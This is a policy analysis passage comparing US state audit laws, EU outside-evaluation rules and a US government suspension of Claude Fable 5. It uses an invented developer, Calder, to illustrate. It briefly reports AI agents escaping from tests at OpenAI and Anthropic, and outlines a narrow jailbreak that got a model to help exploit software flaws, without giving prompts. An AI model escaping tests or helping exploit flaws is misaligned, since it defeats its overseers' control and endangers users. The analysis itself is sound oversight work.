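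According to a California Legislature analysis, the state can seek a civil penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. This makes the framework enforceable, but no outside auditor has to check whether the company is following it. The state has to learn of violations from other sources, such as incident reports, employees or the company's own publications.

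New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports it requires as identical to California's. Both laws have a revenue threshold of $500 million. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

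New York's RAISE Act also called for third-party auditors when it was introduced, but legislators dropped them before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Another bill, published by the New York State Senate, would add third-party verifiers to the law and require the Department of Financial Services office to update its rules as the market for verifiers and the science of catastrophic risk changed.

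### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers in this way and the first to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had support from both parties, passing the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the Act as modelled substantially on California's and New York's laws, but Levi and colleagues point out that its audit requirement goes further than either.

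The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that meet two conditions. First, the company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to perform that many. Second, the company and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

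From 1 January 2028, each such company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit.

#### The standard

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's section on frameworks and reports. The developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. It must follow that framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

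The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. Calder's 200 questions could satisfy the Act, provided its framework described them and its staff used them.

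Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI. The first auditors will probably have to adapt methods from other fields, and two competent firms could examine the same developer quite differently.

#### The auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show that it is competent and has experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Illinois does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice.

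The Act does not define "financial interest". An ordinary audit fee cannot count, because the Act allows it. Shares in the developer would presumably count. If an auditor's parent company also earned $50 million a year from consulting for the developer, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out that auditor, but an Illinois court would have to decide whether the Act does.

#### Access and publication

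The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents at its offices, without copying them or taking notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

The auditor's report must cover:

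- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough power to enforce them;
- the audit's methods, personnel and conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor then signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

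The two state offices can also ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the permitted redactions. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, but it does not give officials a clear right to demand them.

#### Penalties and release

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Grounds include failing to arrange an audit, publish the report or follow the company's own framework. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. The publicity may matter more than the penalty to the largest developers.

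An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but if the auditor finds that the developer broke its framework, the attorney general can act on that violation. If the auditor recommends a better test but finds that the developer followed its framework, the developer can ignore the recommendation.

No clause requires a developer to complete an audit before releasing a model. The closest thing to a permit is a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing one and paying a fee. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, from Cybersecurity Law Report, describes a similar rule in New York. The statement covers details such as the company's address, owners and contacts, so a company with a very poor audit could file one and release a model the next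 day.

### One audit year at Calder

Suppose Calder had revenue of $800 million in 2027 and publishes its framework on 1 January 2028. The framework includes the biology test and the signature from the head of safety. On 1 March Calder releases a model and soon afterwards hires an auditor for a fixed fee.

The auditor spends the spring reading test records in a locked room at Calder's offices. She finds that the head of safety signed the March test two days after the launch. On 1 June she delivers a report that describes this as a material deviation and recommends software that blocks any launch without a signature. Calder has until 1 July to publish the summary and the redacted report. The attorney general may sue over the late signature, but the Act does not require Calder to install the software.

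On 15 July Calder releases a second model. Calder must publish a transparency report at or before the launch, summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The release does not require a new audit, and the auditor's June report does not cover the new model. If the next audit follows the same timetable, its report will reach Calder on 1 June 2029, after customers have used the model for more than ten months, and the public may have to wait until 1 July.

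If Calder's staff skipped the biology test before the July launch, they violated the framework. The next auditor should find the violation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If Calder's transparency report claimed that staff ran the test, that false statement would be a second ground for a penalty.

The state might find out sooner from an employee or from Calder itself. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. Calder must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. An employee could report a violation before the launch, but the Act does not expressly authorize the attorney general to hold back the model while investigating.

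If Calder's staff ran the test and the model passed, the company may have complied fully. The next auditor might criticise the 200 questions when she assesses the company's internal controls, but that will be too late if the model has already helped someone make a weapon.

Calder could avoid some of this by asking an evaluator to test the July model before release. This would not count as a deployment under the Act, which exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. Calder's framework must also explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. But the Act lets Calder decide when to bring them in, and Calder could release the model even if they advised against it.

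### California's register of auditors

California set rules for AI auditors before requiring any audits. AB 1405, enacted in 2026, creates a state register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and firms from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the bill. A companion law, SB 813, concerns standards for independent verifiers.

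AB 1405 does not require developers to hire an auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of an earlier version from 2025, describes the register as preparation in case a future law makes audits mandatory.

A mid-2026 version of the bill, as summarized by CalMatters, has stricter independence rules than the Illinois Act. An auditor could not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit. She also could not conduct a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity. The state could remove an auditor who broke the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

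The four state laws compare as follows. "Large" developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; audits for large ones only | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | AI auditors |
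| Is an audit required? | Yes, every year | No | No | No |
| Audit standard | Compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports | None | None | Rules for the auditor's conduct |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Not specified | Not specified | Registered auditors |
| Who receives the audit report | The developer; then the public and two state offices, with redactions | No report required | No report required | No report required |
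| Main penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general (mid-2026 version) |
| Start date | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Does release depend on an audit? | No | No | No | No |

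Illinois therefore requires audits but has no registration system for auditors. California has one, although it does not require audits. A firm that audits a developer's San Francisco offices to satisfy Illinois law may also need to register in California, depending on which audits AB 1405 covers.

### Who checks the auditors

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and later audits them, and so would be reviewing its own work. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

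Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest before work begins, and independent review of auditors' work. Accreditation, in which an outside body vouches for an audit firm's competence and impartiality, could add a check where appropriate.

Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune disclosed above her article. A rule requiring accreditation could bring Schellman customers and exclude research groups that know more about how models misbehave but have never sought accreditation. A register can also help established auditors by keeping competitors out. BABL AI, which also sells AI audits, supported an early version of AB 1405, according to *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025), published on the company's own website.

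These interests are a good reason to be cautious about the proposed remedies, but Desai is right that the accord lacks the definitions she asks for. The Illinois Act fills only part of that gap. Its rule against financial interests would not clearly stop a firm from auditing controls it had designed, provided the design work was finished and paid for. California's broader test of relationships would be more likely to prevent this, if it survived into the signed law.

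The Illinois Act also puts the risk of punishment on the developer. It has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report, and it does not provide for anyone to inspect the auditor's work. The auditor could still face a claim under other laws or the audit contract, but the developer, the party most likely to notice an error in its favour, has little reason to complain about it.

Companies that might be audited also have commercial interests. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature, according to Citizen Portal, arguing that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. It warned that a register without such standards could lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The warning is fair, because customers may take an auditor's place on the register as proof of quality. But waiting for mature standards would slow their development, since auditors usually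 develop standards by doing audits and comparing results.

### The Carnegie report on verification

On 10 November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out SB 53. The report describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because the companies have most of the technical knowledge. In return, companies disclose their evidence, and government bodies have the power to check the companies' claims.

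The report recommends that California:

- strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI models;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might cause progress to accelerate sharply.

The first recommendation addresses SB 53's main weakness. The state can punish a company for breaking its framework, but the law does not provide for the routine outside inspection that would uncover a violation. An Illinois-style audit would supply some of that inspection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider move from transparency to verification. Better incident reporting would give the state facts about harm that has happened or nearly happened, but it cannot show whether a company that appears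 safe has taken care or has just been lucky.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments will want to go further than SB 53 and be confident that companies have tested a model properly before allowing its release. A yearly compliance report would not be enough for this. Governments would also need evidence about the particular model before launch, and the power to refuse release if the evidence was poor.

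Several contributors have ties to the organisations affected. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Conrad Stosz works at Transluce, which could gain work from stronger assessment requirements. Michael Chen now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which publishes the state's yearly report on incidents under SB 53. The report discloses these affiliations, and the group includes people with ties to developers and people with ties to auditors. Few people understand this field well without having worked for a developer, an evaluator or a government.

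### Yearly audits or approval of each release

The first argument for auditing controls is that AI changes quickly. The National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may last longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. For example, a law that prescribed Calder's 200 questions would have been out of date as soon as models could coach people through practical work, but one that required a suitable test and an outside check on its use would still make sense.

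The same argument applies, with less force, to approving each release. Approval covers the model as it was on the day of the decision, but developers keep changing models afterwards. An auditor can check who has the power to make those changes, whether staff repeat the safety tests after each one, and how the company uses its models internally. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so approving every release could create a queue or encourage hurried reviews.

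But a developer may release three major models between annual audits. A single control failure may be enough to cause a disaster, even if the company followed its rules on every other launch. The auditor can find out why the control failed and prevent a repeat, but she cannot recall a stolen model or undo an attack.

More frequent checks would help. Desai points to a new service that combines an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries may prompt officials to ask questions earlier, but developers write them themselves.

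A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring the auditor to confirm, before each launch, that the developer has run every test it promised in its framework for that model. This check would take much less work than a full audit and would have stopped Calder from skipping its biology test in July. It would not catch a model that passed the 200 questions but was still dangerous. To catch such a model, someone outside the company would have to test it.

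## Required outside evaluation without approval: the European Union

The European Union expects outside evaluators to test the most advanced AI models before release, but developers decide whether the risk is acceptable and do not need anyone else's approval to release a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand evidence, test a model itself and order it off the market.

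The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet these requirements, and its Safety and Security chapter contains the rule on outside evaluators.

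Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her reading goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but does not specify that outsiders must take part. The difference matters for companies that have not signed the Code.

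### The steps before release

A developer that has signed the chapter goes through five steps:

1. It writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks, and finalises it at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the model's risks and tests for them. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. Outside evaluators normally take part in the testing.
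3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risks again.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model.
5. It releases the model.

In the third step, the developer applies a standard it wrote itself. The Code calls for measurable levels of danger and a safety margin in case the tests missed something, but the developer chooses what level is acceptable. One developer might release a model that can break into a small shop's website but not a bank's network, while another might consider the same model too dangerous to release.

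In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office must enforce rules that depend partly on developers' own definitions. Developers also make choices, such as when to stop testing, that they do not have to disclose as choices. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without telling companies what to choose. The model report partly answers her objection because the developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, but the public gets a summary at most.

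The report must also explain how outside evaluators influenced the decision. It includes the evaluators' own reports, where confidentiality allows, and at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can read some of the model's answers.

The report is due by the time of release. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the evaluators' reports.

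### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The developer's own staff test the model for each systemic risk, and the developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test it unless one of two exceptions applies. This testing is part of the full risk assessment, which the developer must complete before release.

The developer chooses the evaluators and must explain the choice in its report. Evaluators must know the particular risk well, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. They must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. The Code does not ban developers from paying evaluators, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from the developer would have trouble meeting this definition.

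The developer has to give evaluators adequate access and resources. As appropriate to the test, these include:

- the model's internal signals, raw outputs and written reasoning;
- the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant training data, standing instructions and earlier test results;
- enough computing power and engineering help;
- enough time, for which the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases.

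Testing the version with the fewest safeguards matters because a finished model may refuse to help a hacker. Evaluators who test only the finished model learn how well it refuses, but not what a thief could do with it after removing the refusals. The guideline on time would also have helped METR, which complained that it had to test OpenAI's o3 in a hurry.

The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without their permission. If it could, it might train the model to pass the same tests next time.

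A separate rule requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, would have more freedom under these terms.

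#### The exception for similarly safe models

A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

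The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm;
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- the developer knows of no difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The exception applies to each risk separately. If a new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor but no better at manipulating people, the developer needs outside evaluators only for hacking.

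Under this exception, the developer makes the safety comparison itself and explains it in the report, and nobody else has to confirm it before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes the exception sound stricter than it is by summarising it as covering models "already proven comparably safe".

#### The exception when nobody is available

The second exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early but fails to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report why it had no evaluator. It can also give that explanation after the release, because the interim report does not have to include it.

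### A launch under the Code

Suppose Calder, the invented developer that tested for biological weapons with 200 written questions, has signed the chapter and plans to release a model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. Its public call for evaluators runs for 20 business days, from 4 to 29 January. The evaluator it appoints tests the model for another 20, from 1 to 26 February, and finds that the model can coach an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

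Calder has to take this finding into account, but it can still conclude that its filters reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It launches the model on 1 March, defending the decision in an interim report. The full report, with the evaluator's findings attached, reaches the AI Office on 22 March. If officials think the filters are too weak, they can intervene, but by then customers will have been using the model for three weeks.

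If no qualified evaluator had answered the call, Calder could have launched even sooner, provided it judged the risk acceptable despite the missing evidence.

### Who signed, and what binds the others

In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so it does not affect most of the signatories, which are smaller companies.

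A company that has not signed the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Meta, for example, could argue that tests by its own staff satisfy Article 55, but the AI Office might not accept this. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters in another way. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he has seen the office's approach firsthand.

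Signing the Code makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can:

- request documents and information;
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
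- fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, far above the $3 million per violation that Illinois can seek.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. It can demand any access an employee has, along with source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests.

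The Commission normally selects experts through an open call, though it can appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly. It checks for shared ownership or staff and considers contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, many of the best-known evaluators could be ineligible because they have agreements with developers. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

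The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do this, the Commission must find an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

This interim order is the closest the system comes to refusing permission. If a whistleblower had sent Calder's test results to the AI Office in late February, the Commission might have used one to stop the March launch. Without an order, the launch goes ahead even if no official has looked at the model. Under a clearance system, Calder would have to wait until the Commission agreed.

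An order issued after release may also come too late if the company has published the model's weights. The Commission can make the company stop offering the model in Europe, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### Notified bodies

The AI Act does require outside approval before sale for some other products. Its rules on "high-risk" systems cover AI for sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces, sorting job applications or guiding a medical device. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, which is a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated to check products against EU law.

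Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out when an AI system must be assessed by a notified body. A company selling a facial identification system can do its own assessment if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards. If it hasn't, or if no suitable standards exist, it generally needs a notified body. Companies selling systems for hiring or credit scoring can assess their own systems. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the existing rules for those products, many of which require a notified body.

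Where the law requires a certificate, the notified body's approval is binding. The company usually chooses and pays the notified body, just as a developer chooses its evaluators under the Code. Serious failures with medical devices have occurred despite the notified bodies' binding authority.

The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

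A facial identification system may need an outside certificate, even though a general-purpose model that can help people attack computer networks does not. A certificate for a general-purpose model would be harder to define. Notified bodies check products with a stated purpose against fixed requirements, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and evaluators still disagree about how to test it.

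### Responsibility after a favourable evaluation

The developer remains responsible for a model even if outside evaluators find nothing wrong. Under the Code, it decides whether to release the model, assigns responsibility for the risks to named parts of its management, and keeps monitoring the model after release. If new evidence seriously weakens its case for safety, it must update its report. The developer also pays any fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

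The Code has no penalty for a careless evaluator, though one that lost its reputation might no longer count as qualified.

A developer also remains responsible for its model after the Commission has examined it. The Commission can close proceedings against a developer and reopen them later, for example if the developer gave it misleading information or the risk has changed significantly. A company likewise remains responsible for its product after a notified body has certified it.

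### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first ones to 29 August, while Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since his firm deals with the office on developers' behalf. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

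The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then sharpened the Commission's tone. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the AI Office asked both companies about the incidents. It sent more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture.

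It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that experts therefore doubt that it applies. A Commission official disagreed, saying the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission has little power over a model, however dangerous, during the months when only its developer uses it.

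In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules, so nobody yet knows how readily it will use its strongest powers.

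### Are the exceptions too wide?

The exception for similarly safe models has a weakness in its third condition, which covers only differences the developer knows about. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they find problems the developer has missed. Two models with the same benchmark scores can also behave differently.

Small gains can also add up. If each new model scores 2% higher than the last and the developer treats each gain as immaterial, the score will have risen by about 22% after ten models (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). The developer would notice this if it always compared new models with the original, but the Code does not clearly prevent it from comparing each one with the latest exempted model instead.

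This exception should rarely cover a new flagship model, because developers build flagships to score higher. It mostly helps with cheaper or slightly revised versions, and there are too few evaluators to spend a month on each of those.

The exception for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator is harder to defend. The developer sets the fee, the confidentiality terms and the timetable, so it can make the work unattractive and then report that nobody suitable applied. The Code requires a genuine search, but the AI Office may not read the developer's account of the search until after the launch.

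If this exception were removed, a shortage of evaluators could block a release that nobody had found to be dangerous. It would be better for the AI Office to supply an evaluator when the developer cannot find one. The Code already allows smaller companies to ask the office for help. The Code's first draft also named the office as a possible tester before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*.

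### Would mandatory approval be too slow?

If the Commission had to approve every release, it could read the evaluators' findings before the public used the model. The usual objection is that approval would delay releases. Outside testing under the Code takes about four weeks. If officials then needed another eight weeks to decide, the process would take about 84 days, while major models come out roughly every 110 days. A queue for approval could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault in a model already in use.

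But speed also adds to the danger. Virkkunen said that companies facing fierce competition did not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing, according to newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. A compulsory wait would apply to every developer selling in Europe, so a careful company would lose less ground to competitors by testing properly.

If the Commission had to approve models, it would also share responsibility for each decision and need enough experts to decide well. Refusing an American model would be politically damaging, since President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

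A smaller change would be to require the full model report ten business days before release. Calder would then have had to send the evaluator's findings by 15 February, so its evaluator would have had to start two weeks earlier. The Commission would have two weeks to read the findings and decide whether to issue an interim order, but it would not have to approve anything.

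## Clearance by government: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two frontier models. No US law requires approval for each AI release, so officials used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to customers the government had approved. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Claude Fable 5 entirely, and the government lifted the restriction 18 days after imposing it.

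### The June executive order

Until then, the federal government had tested models only by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objected that a review with no consequences was not meaningful oversight.

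On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a process with three parts:

1. The government develops classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
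2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Taking part is voluntary. A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

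The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a compulsory licence or permit. That limit applies only to the section itself, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide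 range of a model's hacking abilities.

Amazon researchers then found a narrower method that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, but Dario Amodei resisted.

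On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

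Lutnick warned in the letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a danger without explaining how Amazon's method created it.

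### The legal power behind the letter

The Commerce Department can notify a company by letter that it now needs a licence to export a particular item, as Lutnick's letter did. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), wrote that extending export controls to AI models and access to them was unprecedented.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, questions whether the law applies this broadly. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his letter covered foreigners from every country.

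It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. For example, a French engineer in Boston who asks Fable to correct a program receives the corrected program but never sees Fable's source code or weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

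The department could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model through distillation, in which they ask it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned about this. But the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on sharing code with foreigners inside the United States. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one.

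The essay concludes that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain", but does not call it unlawful. Members of Congress questioned it in a letter of 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office published, and the company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). If he is right, one department can withdraw a model worldwide without consulting the agencies that tested it.

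### How Fable 5 returned

Anthropic's staff met officials repeatedly over the next two weeks, and the company repeated Amazon's work on other models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including its small, older Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the method gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers could check it because the models it named were publicly available.

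Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It reports that the classifier stops Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

A 99% success rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

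1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Anthropic says that the answers that do get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the value of the fix depends on that judgement as well as on the blocking rate.

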